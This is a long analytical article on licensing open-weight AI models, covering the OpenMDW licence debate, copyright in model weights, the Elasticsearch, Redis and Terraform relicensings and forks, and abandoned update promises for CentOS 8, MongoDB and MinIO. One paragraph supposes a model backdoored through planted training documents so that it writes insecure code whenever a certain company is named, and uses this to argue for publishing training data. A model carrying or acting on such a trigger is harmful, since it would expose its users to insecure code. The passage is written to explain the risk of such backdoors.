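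Dolan also relied on precedent. The OSI had approved the OCLC Research Public License 2.0, which ends a user's rights if they sue a contributor for any kind of intellectual property infringement, and the Open Source Definition does not mention termination. This is a reasonable argument about consistency, but Dolan admitted to being unfamiliar with the OCLC licence and suspected that most people on the list were too. Fontana also argued that the OSI should not approve OpenMDW under a looser standard for AI, because it works as an ordinary software licence.

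### What counts as one release

Fontana noted that "Model Materials" can include several models and that the licence does not require the developer to publish them together. A user who brings a copyright claim over model A, published on one website, might therefore lose their rights to the documentation for unrelated models B and C, published on another. Fontana doubted that the drafters intended this, but thought the text left the question open.

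Dolan replied that each provision of materials under the licence is a separate agreement. A claim against model A would not affect models B and C if the developer had supplied them separately, and the agreement does not cover later releases. But the licence does not define a release, as Dolan acknowledged, and one release can span several repositories. The foundation could encourage developers to list the contents of each release in the model card or a separate file, though Dolan did not think the licence needed to change.

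The list of a release's contents that Fontana requests would be useful even to people who never intend to sue. If a developer puts the weights in one repository and the safety test set in another that has no licence file, a downstream user cannot tell whether they may republish the tests. The developer could answer that question by publishing the list on the day of release, when it still has staff who know the answer.

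### A fixed text

Duane O'Brien, executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), wrote in *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (16 September 2026) that the OSI had encouraged the submission and that the process would be "messy". It is unclear whether the OSI's board has since approved or rejected the licence. Neither decision would change the rights of people who already have models under it.

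A new version of OpenMDW would not change the terms of models already released. Dolan preferred an official explanation to a revision partly because "released models keep the license text they shipped with". This protects users, since OpenMDW has no equivalent of section 9 of the Open Game License, which Wizards of the Coast invoked when it tried to deauthorise version 1.0a. If the Linux Foundation published a version 2.0 that let developers end the licence on thirty days' notice, a hospital using a model under version 1.1 could ignore the new version.

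For the same reason, the foundation cannot correct the licences of models already released to fix the paragraph that Chestek criticised. Each developer would have to offer its weights again under the corrected text. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, posted on the licence's website under the username cross (2026), counted 48 groups of models and releases from 12 groups of publishers under version 1.0 or 1.1 by the end of August.

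That is possible while the developer is still active. Arcee AI moved its entire Trinity family, including the compressed variants, to the new licence (*Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*). People who already had a model could keep their earlier terms or take the new ones. A developer could also publish a statement that it treats the paragraph as a disclaimer, which would give users something to rely on in court. If the developer has closed, there may be nobody with the authority to do either, and derived models will keep circulating with the old text.

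### Copyright in the weights

The power to revoke a copyright licence has little effect if the developer has no copyright. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Dolan said of a file of weights: "It's basically data at that point. There's not copyrightable works in there." The law is unsettled. In *For Approval*, Colagioia (2026) quoted another participant in the review as writing, "We don't know yet what, if any, legal regime might protect models."

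US law offers several arguments against copyright protection for model weights. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that copyright requires originality and that hard work alone is not enough. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the author of a work must be human, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts does not generally give a person enough control over an AI system's output to make them its author. Engineers are in a similar position, because they choose a model's training data, architecture and settings, but an optimisation program calculates the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

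The case against copyright in weights looks stronger, although a developer could argue that choosing training data is creative, like choosing poems for an anthology, and that *Thaler* did not rule out copyright in works that people make with the help of AI. The anthology comparison is weak because nobody can read a developer's selection in the weights the way readers can see an editor's selection in an anthology. A court could still decide differently about weights, since *Thaler* and the Copyright Office's report dealt with AI outputs.

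It is also doubtful that the European database right covers model weights. The right rewards investment in collecting or checking existing data, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that money spent on creating data does not count. Training creates the weights, so money spent on it probably does not count either.

Other people may have rights in the weights even if the developer has none. In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that models which had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. That same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the training pictures. An irrevocable licence from the developer would not protect a user against a songwriter's claim.

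### What a developer could still revoke

If copyright does not protect the weights, withdrawing the licence would affect different parts of a release differently.

| Part of the release | Developer's likely right | If the developer could withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Possibly none | Users could continue to run, copy and change them |
| Code | Copyright | Users would have to replace it with their own |
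| Model card, reports and test questions | Copyright in the wording | Users could cite the results but not republish the text |
| Training or running method | A patent, if the developer has one | Users would have to avoid the method |

Trade secret law adds almost no protection because publication destroys secrecy, as Dolan told the review list. A developer might therefore have more power to take back its test set than its model. The lawsuit clause would also be weaker than either side of the debate assumed, because a plaintiff who lost the licence could keep running the weights with independently written code unless a patent prevented it.

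A contract can restrict the use of data that copyright does not protect, but mainly against people who agreed to the contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the discs and resold access to the listings online. A federal appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but enforced the licence because Zeidenberg had accepted its terms. The court added that the licence would not bind someone who found a copy on the street. Other US courts are less willing to enforce such terms. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a contract claim over copied song lyrics because federal copyright law displaced it.

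Suppose a hospital clicks "I agree" on a developer's download page, and a student later gets the same weights from another website without agreeing to anything. If the contract let the developer end the hospital's use of the model and the hospital kept using it, the developer could sue for breach, though it might struggle to prove any loss because the model is free. The developer would probably have no claim against the student.

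OpenMDW gives a developer even less basis for a contract claim. Users do not promise to stop using the model on request, and they accept the agreement by "exercising rights granted" under it. Someone who only runs the weights could argue that the weights carry no copyright, so they exercised no granted right and never accepted the agreement. Anyone who redistributes the model must include a copy of the agreement, which would show later recipients the terms but would not by itself mean they had agreed to them.

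## Elasticsearch, Redis and Terraform: promises not to change the licence

A hospital that uses a model under OpenMDW-1.1 keeps those terms for that model, but the developer can release the model's successor under a stricter licence. This is relicensing, which differs from revocation because earlier versions keep their old terms. Between 2021 and 2024, the companies behind three widely used programs relicensed them, and two of those companies had publicly promised not to.

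Elasticsearch searches large collections of documents and logs. Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly, and Terraform sets up servers and networks from a written description. Their makers (Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp) gave the programs away and earned money from hosting, support and extra features. All three companies complained that others sold the same software without contributing enough to it. Elastic and Redis mainly meant cloud providers such as Amazon.

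### The right to relicense

A program with many authors has many copyright owners, so a company needs a legal basis for putting their work under new terms. If its own employees wrote everything, the company owns the copyright and can choose any licence.

A company that accepts code from outsiders may ask them to sign a contributor licence agreement (CLA) first. HashiCorp needed a CLA because the Mozilla Public License 2.0 (MPL) requires anyone who distributes a modified file to keep it under the MPL. According to *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* (Edge, 2023), contributors gave HashiCorp an irrevocable right to sublicense their work, which let the company set any terms it wanted.

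A company does not need a CLA to put permissively licensed code under stricter terms. BSD, which covered Redis, and Apache 2.0, which covered Elasticsearch, let anyone include the code in a product with stricter terms if they keep the original notices. The programmer DeVault (2024), in *Redict is an independent, copyleft fork of Redis®*, points out that the company Redis did not own the copyright in the Redis code and relied on the same permission as everybody else. In *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic*, written after Elastic changed its licence, DeVault (2021) had told readers never to sign a CLA. That was good advice for Terraform's contributors, but it would not have protected people who gave code to Redis under BSD.

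A project is hardest to relicense if it has no CLA and uses a copyleft licence, which requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. The Linux kernel is an example. Tens of thousands of contributors own parts of it, and Edge considers relicensing it effectively impossible, even if the project one day needs a new licence.

The developer of an open-weight model rarely needs outsiders' permission to change the licence for its next release, because its own employees train the model and the versions that outsiders fine-tune are not usually incorporated into later releases.

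### Elasticsearch

In February 2018, Elastic announced that it would publish the source code of X-Pack, its set of add-ons, alongside its open-source code but under a more restrictive licence. In *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, told users that "All existing Apache 2.0-licensed code maintains the same license, nothing changes" and "We will remain an open source company." In April, Elastic stated that it had not changed the licence of any of the Apache 2.0 code in Elasticsearch and three related products, "and we never will", as quoted in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, a post by AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

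In January 2021, Banon announced in Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* that, from version 7.11, users would have to choose between the Elastic License and the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Under the SSPL, a company that offers the program as a service must publish the source code of the software it uses to manage that service. AWS reported that Elastic had added the footnote "circumstances have changed" to the page containing the 2018 promise. Unlike the February 2018 post, the 2021 announcement ended with a disclaimer about forward-looking statements, which expressly covered statements about licensing.

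Users kept version 7.10 and everything before it under Apache 2.0. Most could also use new versions free of charge, and over 90% of new downloads were already the edition under the Elastic License. Cloud providers could no longer sell later versions as a service on the old terms, and everyone else lost the assurance that they could start such a business themselves or buy hosting from several competing companies.

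At least some people had relied on the promise. Peter Zaitsev, co-founder of the database company Percona, called it an important factor for many contributors (InfoQ, 2021).

### Redis

Redis Labs, as the company was then called, promised to keep Redis's licence in response to a misunderstanding. In August 2018, it changed the licence of some add-on modules so that nobody else could sell them, and many people thought that Redis itself had stopped being open source. Salvatore Sanfilippo, Redis's creator, wrote on the blog antirez that Redis "is, and will remain, BSD licensed". On 22 August, the company wrote in its own post, "It is BSD and will always remain BSD" (Redis, 2018). Yiftach Shoolman, a co-founder, repeated the assurance on the forum Hacker News, according to Valkey's *Documentation*.

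Sanfilippo stepped down as maintainer in 2020. On 20 March 2024, Redis (2024) announced that it would release the program from version 7.4 onward under either the SSPL or its own Redis Source Available License, which forbids offering the program to others as a managed service. Outside contributors would now have to sign a CLA.

Redis confirmed that the change was not retroactive, so people could use the BSD versions indefinitely. It also promised to backport critical security patches to them until the release of Redis Community Edition 9.0. That promise was narrower than "always", but its stated end let users plan around it. Competing hosts needed a commercial agreement to offer any version newer than the BSD ones.

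### Terraform

HashiCorp moved Terraform and its other main products from the MPL to the Business Source License 1.1 (BSL) on 10 August 2023. It had made no promise as explicit as those of the other two companies. Its 2021 share prospectus, quoted in Runtime's *As HashiCorp adopts the BSL*, praised the role of open source in infrastructure software, but that was not a commitment. The introduction to its CLA came closest, stating that the agreement's purpose was to "ensure that our projects remain licensed under Free and Open Source licenses". Edge found that HashiCorp had since changed "Free and Open Source licenses" to "source code-available licenses".

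The database company MariaDB developed the BSL in 2013. The licence lets people read, change and redistribute the code, but the owner can restrict commercial use for a limited time, after which each version becomes open source. HashiCorp prohibited competing products and set the period at four years, so Terraform code it released in October 2023 returns to the MPL in October 2027. This change is a useful commitment because it takes effect without any further decision by the company. It would be worth less for a model, because a developer that released weights on the same terms in December 2022 would only now be making them fully open.

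Most users could carry on as before, but HashiCorp told vendors of competing services that they could no longer use "future releases, bug fixes, or security patches". HashiCorp's FAQ defined a competing product as one sold to third parties that significantly overlapped with a HashiCorp commercial product. A small company could not be sure whether its product counted, because it did not know how HashiCorp would apply this definition or what HashiCorp would sell in future. HashiCorp partly addressed this by saying that if it later launched a rival to a company's existing product, the company could keep using Terraform in that product without breaking the licence.

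### Whether anyone could have sued

No court appears to have ruled on whether a company is legally bound by a promise about future licences made in a blog post. The first dispute would be over the wording. Elastic could argue that "the Apache 2.0 code" meant the code that existed in 2018, which is still under Apache 2.0. Redis would find that argument harder to make, because its readers were asking whether the project would stay open, and "always" is a clear answer.

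A contract claim would be weak because the companies addressed the public and asked for nothing in return. Promissory estoppel fits better because it requires only that someone relied on the promise, not that they gave something for it. A firm that had started a Redis hosting business in 2019 could cite the post, its own investment and the company's obvious wish to be believed. But it could still use and develop version 7.2, so its loss would be the cost of doing that or of moving to a fork, an independent project that continues from a copy of the last acceptable version.

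Terraform's contributors had more helpful wording because it appeared in the agreement itself, in the introduction. However, courts generally use an introduction only to interpret unclear clauses, and the clause on sublicensing was clear. A CLA can instead put the limit in its binding terms. For example, the Free Software Foundation promises authors who transfer their copyrights to it that it will distribute their work only as free software.

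Even a winning claimant would probably receive only money, since a court is unlikely to order a company to write new software and give it away. If moving to a fork costs $80,000, few firms would sue to recover it. All three companies could therefore expect to pay almost no damages, and their promises depended almost entirely on how much reputation and business they would lose by breaking them.

### How the forks formed

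Amazon had been selling Elasticsearch as a service and wanted to continue, so on 12 April 2021 it forked version 7.10.2 as OpenSearch, under Apache 2.0. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) found nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the change and later worked on OpenSearch. Five were Amazon employees, including one who had left Elastic for Amazon in November 2020. Amazon owned OpenSearch until September 2024, when it handed the project to the Linux Foundation. The project released version 3.0 in May 2025.

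Valkey had a better start because outsiders had helped to run Redis. Six active contributors, one each from Alibaba, Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Huawei and Tencent, launched it under the Linux Foundation eight days after the licence change. One of the leading figures, Madelyn Olson of Amazon, had been a member of the Redis core team. In DevClass' *One year ago Redis changed its license*, she recalled learning that she had lost that role when the company deleted it from the governance document.

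Terraform's users first published a manifesto asking HashiCorp for an open-source licence. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had supported it by 25 August 2023, when the organisers announced the fork that became OpenTofu. The Linux Foundation accepted the project on 20 September, and its first stable version, 1.6, came out by January 2024, according to Voss in *The Terms You Did Not Sign*. The founding sponsors, such as Spacelift and env0, sold products that worked with Terraform, so the new licence directly threatened their businesses.

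OpenTofu and Valkey are both active in late 2026. Linuxiac's *OpenTofu 1.13 IaC Tool Brings Windows ARM64 Support, Smarter Planning* (2026) covered a release on 30 September. Valkey (2026) announced version 9.2 on 19 November, after updating its version 7, 8 and 9 lines on a single day in September. Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026) reports that Cloud.gov, a hosting platform for US agencies, is requiring its Redis users to move to Valkey by 15 January 2027.

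Redict, a second fork of Redis, failed even though it made a stronger legal promise than Valkey. DeVault started it in March 2024 under a copyleft licence, to keep the code free, and without a CLA, so every contributor would have had to agree to a later licence change. Valkey kept the permissive BSD licence, which lets anyone make a closed version. But Valkey had the support of the large companies, and Redict did not attract enough people to maintain it. Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026) reported that DeVault ended the project in November 2026 and advised users to move to Valkey.

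### The return to open source

Elastic added the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) as a third licence option in August 2024, and Redis added it in May 2025, starting with version 8. The AGPL is a copyleft licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to give its users the source code. Both companies could then call their programs open source again. Banon wrote in a post for Elastic that the change would remove any questions people might have. Redis's chief executive admitted that the restrictive licences had damaged the company's relationship with its community.

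These were partial reversals. Unlike Apache 2.0 and BSD, the AGPL does not let a company put the code into a closed product, and the restrictive licences remained available alongside it. APMdigest noted that Elastic's ready-to-run downloads did not change. DeVault advised Redict's users not to go back to Redis, because its CLA would let the company relicense again.

### What relicensing cost the companies

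Foster used commits (saved changes to the code) from the projects' public records to measure who wrote the code before and after each change, and matched regular contributors to employers through their profiles, email addresses and manual searches. Regular contributors were those with at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the other projects. The leading company in the table is the one with the most regular contributors.

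| Project and period | Leading company | Its regular contributors | Regular contributors from elsewhere | Leading company's share of added code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before | Elastic | 67 | 3 | 96% |
| Elasticsearch, year after | Elastic | 65 | 2 | 96% |
| OpenSearch, first year | Amazon | 7 | 2 | 80% |
| OpenSearch, year to September 2024 | Amazon | 40 | 6 | 63% |
| Terraform, year before | HashiCorp | 21 | 2 | 93% |
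| Terraform, year after | HashiCorp | 24 | 2 | 90% |
| OpenTofu, first year | Spacelift | 10 | 21 | 55% |
| Redis, year before | Redis | 6 | 12 | 80% |
| Redis, six months after | Redis | 7 | 0 | 75% |
| Valkey, first six months | Amazon | 13 | 16 | 18% |

Redis lost all its regular outside contributors, who had made 54% of the commits before the change. The company itself had added 80% of the code, but a few very large changes inflated that figure, so it understates how much the outsiders mattered. Eighteen of Valkey's 29 contributors had worked on Redis. Elastic and HashiCorp had hardly any outside help, so they lost almost none. The threat of losing outside contributors can therefore restrain only a company that relies on them, and most AI developers are more like Elastic than Redis in this respect.

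The study covers only three relicensings, which Foster chose because each produced a lasting fork. Such forks are unusual. Vendors had moved about 18 projects away from open-source licences since 2018, and Foster found only two other sustained forks, both following the same decisions by Elastic and HashiCorp. Commits also don't capture user support, planning or reviews.

It is less clear that the companies gained financially. RedMonk's *Software licensing changes and their impact on financial outcomes* (2024) examined the revenue, market value and net income of MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, the listed companies that had made such a licence change. Revenue grew at about the same rate after the change as before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's grew moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable.

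RedMonk, an analyst firm that counted three of the four among its clients, acknowledged that it could not know how they would have done under their old licences. Their growth might have slowed without the change. Confluent had changed its licence before listing its shares, so there was no earlier public data to compare. The results do not rule out a financial benefit, but a company that breaks its promise for money should not count on a large one.

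Broader data are also mixed. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (2026) compared activity after projects adopted their first and last licences. Moves from restrictive to permissive licences were associated with lower activity in C projects and higher activity in Python projects. The three disputes involved moves in the opposite direction, and a project may change its licence because its activity is already changing.

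### Forking a model

The successful forks had permission to continue, the source code, tools to build the program, people who could maintain it and companies willing to pay them. An open-weight release under a permissive licence provides the permission and a working model. It usually lacks the training data and training code, which are a model's equivalent of source code.

OpenTofu shows most clearly how source code differs from model weights. None of its regular contributors had worked on Terraform before, but they could read the code, find the part responsible for a fault, change it and test the result. Engineers usually cannot open a file of weights and find the numbers that make a model recommend the wrong dose of a drug.

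They can still fine-tune it. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided, particularly on subjects censored in China. Perplexity did this without access to the original training data. Companies can also train a model on large amounts of new text, which changes it more deeply, though they risk weakening abilities it already has.

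Suppose a user discovers that somebody planted documents in a model's training data so that the model writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company. Engineers with the data and training code could search for the documents, delete them and retrain the model. If they had only the weights, they could train it to respond safely to that company's name, but they could not search the data for other triggers, so their fork might keep a fault for years that they could not find.

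Publishing the data and code removes that obstacle, but anyone forking the model would still need funding for the computing to retrain it. Anyone can compile Redis on a laptop in minutes. Training BLOOM, whose developers did publish its data and code, took 384 specialised processors about three and a half months.

New versions of a model are also harder for a fork to match than new versions of software. Mitchell explains that when a company relicenses software, the new terms matter because they apply to the difference between the old release and the new one. If the old version has 100,000 lines and the company adds 2,000, a fork needs to replace only the 2,000. A developer that trains its next model from scratch produces a new set of weights. A fork of the old model starts with none of the improvements, and its maintainers cannot see how the developer achieved them.

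Skilled people may be the easiest part to replace. In *ValkeyConf 2026*, Pham (2026) reports that Valkey has had its most active quarter for contributions and that AI-assisted development is speeding up new code. The same tools can help a small team fine-tune and test a model.

Funders have less reason to support a fork of a model than a fork of Redis. Thousands of programs use Redis's own command format, so a hosting company that lost Redis needed a compatible replacement. A host that loses access to a developer's next model can offer another developer's open weights instead, often with small changes to its customers' software. Customers who have spent heavily on fine-tuning and safety tests would have to repeat that work on the replacement, but there may be too few of them to pay for a fork of the old model.

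## CentOS Linux 8 and MongoDB: promises of security updates

Most users of a free program rely on others to fix it and publish updates. In December 2020, users of CentOS Linux 8, a free operating system for servers, learned that its updates would stop more than seven years before the published date, although their licences did not change.

CentOS Linux was a copy of Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), which Red Hat sells by subscription. The CentOS team compiled it from Red Hat's published source code, so both systems could run the same software. Volunteers started the project, Red Hat hired the core team in 2014, and IBM bought Red Hat in 2019.

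### The 2029 date

In mid-2020, the CentOS Project's download page said that updates would end on 30 June 2024 for version 7 and 31 May 2029 for version 8. On 8 December, Bowen (2020) announced in *CentOS Project shifts focus to CentOS Stream* that version 8 would instead end in December 2021. Version 7 kept its date, so people who had upgraded to version 8 lost updates two and a half years before those still on version 7.

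Rich Bowen of Red Hat advised users to move to CentOS Stream, which receives changes shortly before RHEL does, but many users had wanted an exact copy of RHEL. One administrator commented below the announcement that they ran ten CentOS machines for every RHEL server and had just begun moving to version 8. A developer whose employer paid for RHEL built software on CentOS at home, knowing it would work the same way on the company's servers.

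Another user wrote on the CentOS Project's mailing list that they had moved several servers to version 8 in the previous year because of the 2029 date. Mike McGrath of Red Hat agreed that the timing "isn't great", but pointed out that most users were still on version 7. Those on version 8 could switch to Stream without reinstalling and get updates until 2024, which would cover about half of the ten years they might have expected.

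Matthew Phelps wrote on the same list that users could see the change as a breach of contract (CentOS Project, 2020). Bowen replied, "That page was never a contract." Phelps conceded that this might be true, but called the change a major breach of trust and asked Red Hat to delay it until version 9. That would have been fairer, because nobody had yet installed version 9 or planned around its dates.

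The 2029 date may have been a mistake. In *Changing CentOS in mid-stream*, on the news site LWN, the reader joib (2020) relayed an account from an unnamed insider. According to the insider, somebody assumed that version 8 would last as long as earlier versions and put the date on a wiki page while Red Hat was still considering the change. Another reader found it hard to believe that nobody had checked what users were being told. The account is second-hand, but even if it is right, users could not have known about the error. CERN, the European physics laboratory, also recorded 2029 as the original end of support.

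### Red Hat's decision

Red Hat's *CentOS Stream* (2020) described the decision as a change in the company's "sponsorship" of CentOS Linux, and argued that investing fully in Stream would bring outside developers closer to the work on RHEL. *Balancing the needs around the CentOS platform*, a post on the CentOS Project's blog, defended the decision by arguing that pursuing both systems would mean doing both poorly. It admitted that the board had known the change might leave some users without the system they needed.

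Many commenters thought Red Hat wanted to turn free users into paying customers. That is plausible, though in early 2021 the company also began offering free RHEL subscriptions for up to 16 production machines.

CentOS's own board could not hold Red Hat to the date. *Minutes for CentOS Board of Directors for 2020-11-11* (Oulevey, 2020) records that Red Hat's chief technology officer presented the plan in November and that a majority approved the resulting resolutions. Johnny Hughes, a long-serving CentOS developer, explained on the CentOS Project's mailing list that Red Hat's representative could have used the project's rules to dictate the vote. The board knew this and chose to negotiate.

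### The last six weeks

A second dispute, in November 2021, was over whether users would get updates for even the shortened period. The CentOS Project's *CentOS Linux EOL* gave 31 December as the end date, but also stated that updates would stop after the final release, version 8.5, and its accompanying fixes. The project had added this rule in case it could not finish version 8.5 by the end date. But the release came out six weeks before that date, and Hughes told users that the rules now allowed further fixes only for flaws with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10.

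A user objected in the ticket *CentOS Linux 8 support withdrawn 6 weeks early* (trevorh, 2021). One board member refused to ask anybody to work through the holidays for a system that was about to end. Another participant wrote that the board "cannot compel anyone to do work that they don't want to do." Carl George and Hughes, who routinely built the updates, then offered to continue until 31 December but did not guarantee how quickly each fix would appear. Hughes had built about 95% of all CentOS Linux updates for at least 16 years.

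The published support date for a system running on a huge number of servers therefore depended on two people's willingness to do the work and on the company that paid them. A small AI developer's promise to repair a model could easily depend on even fewer people, and a published date will not help users if the engineer who understands the model's safety training leaves.

The CentOS Project moved version 8 to an archive, where people could still download it. Its *CentOS-8 (2011) Release Notes* state that version 8 will receive no more updates.

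### AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux

CloudLinux, which already sold a system based on RHEL, responded by announcing a free replacement, which became AlmaLinux. cPanel, whose software manages web servers, promised to support it. Gregory Kurtzer, a co-founder of CentOS, started Rocky Linux. Both projects published stable versions by the middle of 2021, so users had at least six months to move.

A foundation now maintains AlmaLinux 8, and support runs until May 2029, according to DEV Community. People who switched regained roughly the support period that CentOS had promised, but they had to pay for the move themselves.

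The replacements, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux, didn't have to find and correct every fault themselves. Red Hat was still repairing RHEL 8 for its paying customers and publishing the source code, so they could rebuild its fixes. In June 2023 Red Hat limited its public source releases to CentOS Stream, and AlmaLinux stopped trying to reproduce RHEL exactly and aimed for compatibility instead.

People who take over an abandoned model will rarely have such a source of repairs. A developer might stop updating the open weights but keep improving the same model on its own servers. Outsiders could see that the hosted version no longer gave a dangerous answer, but they would have to find their own way to fix the downloaded one.

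### MongoDB's patches

MongoDB offered its database program under the AGPL until October 2018, when it switched to the SSPL, the licence that Elastic and Redis later used. MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* confirms that existing versions stayed under the AGPL. But the company applied the SSPL to everything released after 16 October, "including patch fixes for prior versions" (MongoDB, 2018).

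*Update license files for MongoDB Community Edition* (Fernandez Marina), the ticket for the license change, lists versions 3.6.9 and 4.0.4, which were routine updates to existing series. Someone running 4.0.3 could keep it under the AGPL forever, but had to accept the SSPL to get the next security fix. The older 3.4 series was an exception and stayed under the AGPL until support for it ended in early 2020, according to *MongoDB license change and security support* (Beucler, 2020).

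Most companies could still install the patches for free. The licence change hurt hosting companies, which would have had to publish the code of their services, and organisations whose lawyers had not yet approved the SSPL. Zaitsev (2018) wrote in *Percona Statement on MongoDB Community Server License Change* that legal reviews could take weeks, during which these organisations could not use even the patches. Percona competed with MongoDB, but the objection is fair because MongoDB could have announced the change in advance.

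Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a free operating system, was in a worse position because it does not accept the SSPL as a free licence. De Decker (2019), in *Please remove dependency on mongodb*, quotes a Debian maintainer who concluded that keeping the last AGPL version without access to the company's fixes was "not a viable option." Debian therefore left MongoDB out of its next release.

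Older Debian systems still included MongoDB 2.4 and 3.2. Sylvain Beucler, who worked on their security updates, warned that copying SSPL-licensed fixes into the older AGPL-licensed code would violate MongoDB's licence. He also warned that the database was too complex for non-specialists to write their own fixes. Roberto Sánchez, another Debian developer, agreed, although he had already copied one fix whose functional part added only seven lines and removed one. The newer versions had also changed so much that it would be hard to tell whether a new flaw existed in the old ones. Both developers favoured dropping support.

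In *Security (CVE) patches are not AGPL licensed*, a request on MongoDB's tracker, Alex Murray asked the company to offer just the security fixes under the AGPL as well. MongoDB closed the request, and its *Software and Documentation* still applies the SSPL to patches for earlier versions.

An AI developer could do the same. It could release a model under Apache 2.0, discover that the model gives dangerous medical advice, and publish corrected weights under a licence that prohibits commercial use. A company selling a product based on the model could then keep the faulty version or negotiate for the corrected one. It might argue that copyright does not protect the weights, but few companies would want to rely on that argument for a medical product. A promise of safety patches should therefore state that each patch will carry the same licence as the model it repairs.

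### HashiCorp and Redis

When HashiCorp changed its licence on 10 August 2023, it promised to keep backporting critical security patches to existing versions under the MPL, "as available", until 31 December. Mitchell, in *HashiCorp’s New Licensing* (2023), called this a "responsible gesture". HashiCorp's *License FAQ* (2023) lists 1.5.7 as the last MPL version of Terraform and 1.14.8 as the last MPL version of Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys.

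The fixed date was useful to people planning a fork. A group at LF Edge, a Linux Foundation project, started from the 1.14 series of Vault because HashiCorp would keep updating it until the end of the year. The group knew when it would have to take over the repairs, but less than five months was a short time to find maintainers.

Redis's promise of BSD patches until version 9.0 was harder for users to plan around. Redis controls when that version is released, so users could not know whether they had one year of patches or five. A delay would extend support, but users still could not budget for its end. A developer that wants to tie the end of support to a new release can add a minimum period, such as "until version 9.0 or March 2027, whichever is later".

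### MinIO

The company behind MinIO, a program for storing large collections of files, withdrew its free maintenance in stages. It's FOSS reports that in May 2025 it removed most of the management features from the free edition's web interface. In October, the same month a security fix came out, it stopped publishing ready-to-run copies, so users who wanted the fix had to compile the program themselves.

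InfoQ's *MinIO GitHub Repository in Maintenance Mode* (2025) reported that MinIO put its project into maintenance mode in December 2025. The project accepted no new features or outside changes, and critical security fixes "may be evaluated on a case-by-case basis", according to a copy of the notice kept by a fork of MinIO. The company archived the repository in February 2026 and again on 25 April, with a notice that nobody was maintaining it. The code remains available under the AGPL.

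Users soon needed a fix. In April 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-41145 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described a flaw in MinIO that let anyone who knew a valid access key write files without the matching secret key. MinIO had a well-known default access key, so some installations were easy to attack. OSV's *GHSA-9c4q-hq6p-c237*, an advisory about the same part of the code, lists every release from May 2023 to the last open-source one as vulnerable.

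The NVD entry advised users of the open-source program to upgrade to AIStor, the company's commercial product. AIStor has a free edition, but that edition runs only on a single server and has a different licence. People who stayed on the open-source version could block the dangerous type of request before it reached MinIO, or switch to a fork such as SILO.

The table compares the terms in these cases.

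| Software | Promised fixes | End of the promise | Licence for fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CentOS Linux 8 | Updates | 31 May 2029, later changed to 31 December 2021 | Unchanged |
| MongoDB 3.6 and 4.0 | Patches for supported versions | End of each version's support | SSPL after 16 October 2018 |
| HashiCorp's MPL versions | Critical security patches, "as available" | 31 December 2023 | MPL until that date |
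| Redis's BSD versions | Critical security patches, "as available" | Release of version 9.0 | BSD until that release |
| MinIO's free edition, from December 2025 | Critical fixes, case by case | No date given | AGPL, but the April 2026 fix was in AIStor |

### Suing over a free promise

Suppose a company moved 200 servers to CentOS Linux 8 in mid-2020 because security updates were promised until 2029, then spent $60,000 moving them to AlmaLinux. The company had paid nothing for CentOS, so it would probably have to argue that it had reasonably relied on the promise.

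The company would have trouble deciding whom to sue. The CentOS Project published the date, but Red Hat paid for the work and described itself as a sponsor. Red Hat could also point to the project's release notes, which offered no assurance about security, and to the warranty disclaimers in the software's licences. Disclaimers about the quality of software do not directly address how long updates will last, but they make relying on a free web page look less reasonable. As with relicensing, few users would have enough money at stake to sue.

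The CentOS date was clear, but a company that promises patches "as available" can say that none was available. MinIO said only that it might consider a fix, and reminded users that the AGPL obliges nobody to support or maintain the program. HashiCorp made a somewhat stronger promise, calling the guidance in its FAQ "binding" and telling users they could rely on it, but it did not promise to produce a patch for every critical flaw.

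### Paid support

Several companies sell maintenance for software that the original projects no longer support. Help Net Security's *CloudLinux provides extended lifecycle support for CentOS 8 until late 2025* describes round-the-clock support for four years after the project stopped updating it. OpenLogic sells support for CentOS 8 until 31 December 2026. Docker's *MinIO End of Life* (2026) advertises up to five years of patches for abandoned software, including MinIO.

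A good support contract specifies the versions it covers, the end date, how quickly the supplier must respond and what the customer receives if the supplier fails to do what it promised. A response time is easier to promise than a repair time, so buyers should check which one they are getting. Red Hat, for example, promises premium subscribers a first reply within an hour for the most serious problems, but fixing them may take much longer.

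Suppose ten hospitals each pay a developer $40,000 a year to maintain a model until the end of 2029. The developer must answer a report of dangerous advice within four hours and supply a fix or a workaround within ten working days. If it abandons the model, it loses the remaining fees and owes each hospital $40,000. Maintenance costs $600,000 a year and the fees bring in $400,000, so the developer could save $200,000 by stopping before the final year. But if it had an 80% chance of having to pay the $400,000 penalty, its expected damages would be $320,000, so it would do better to continue.

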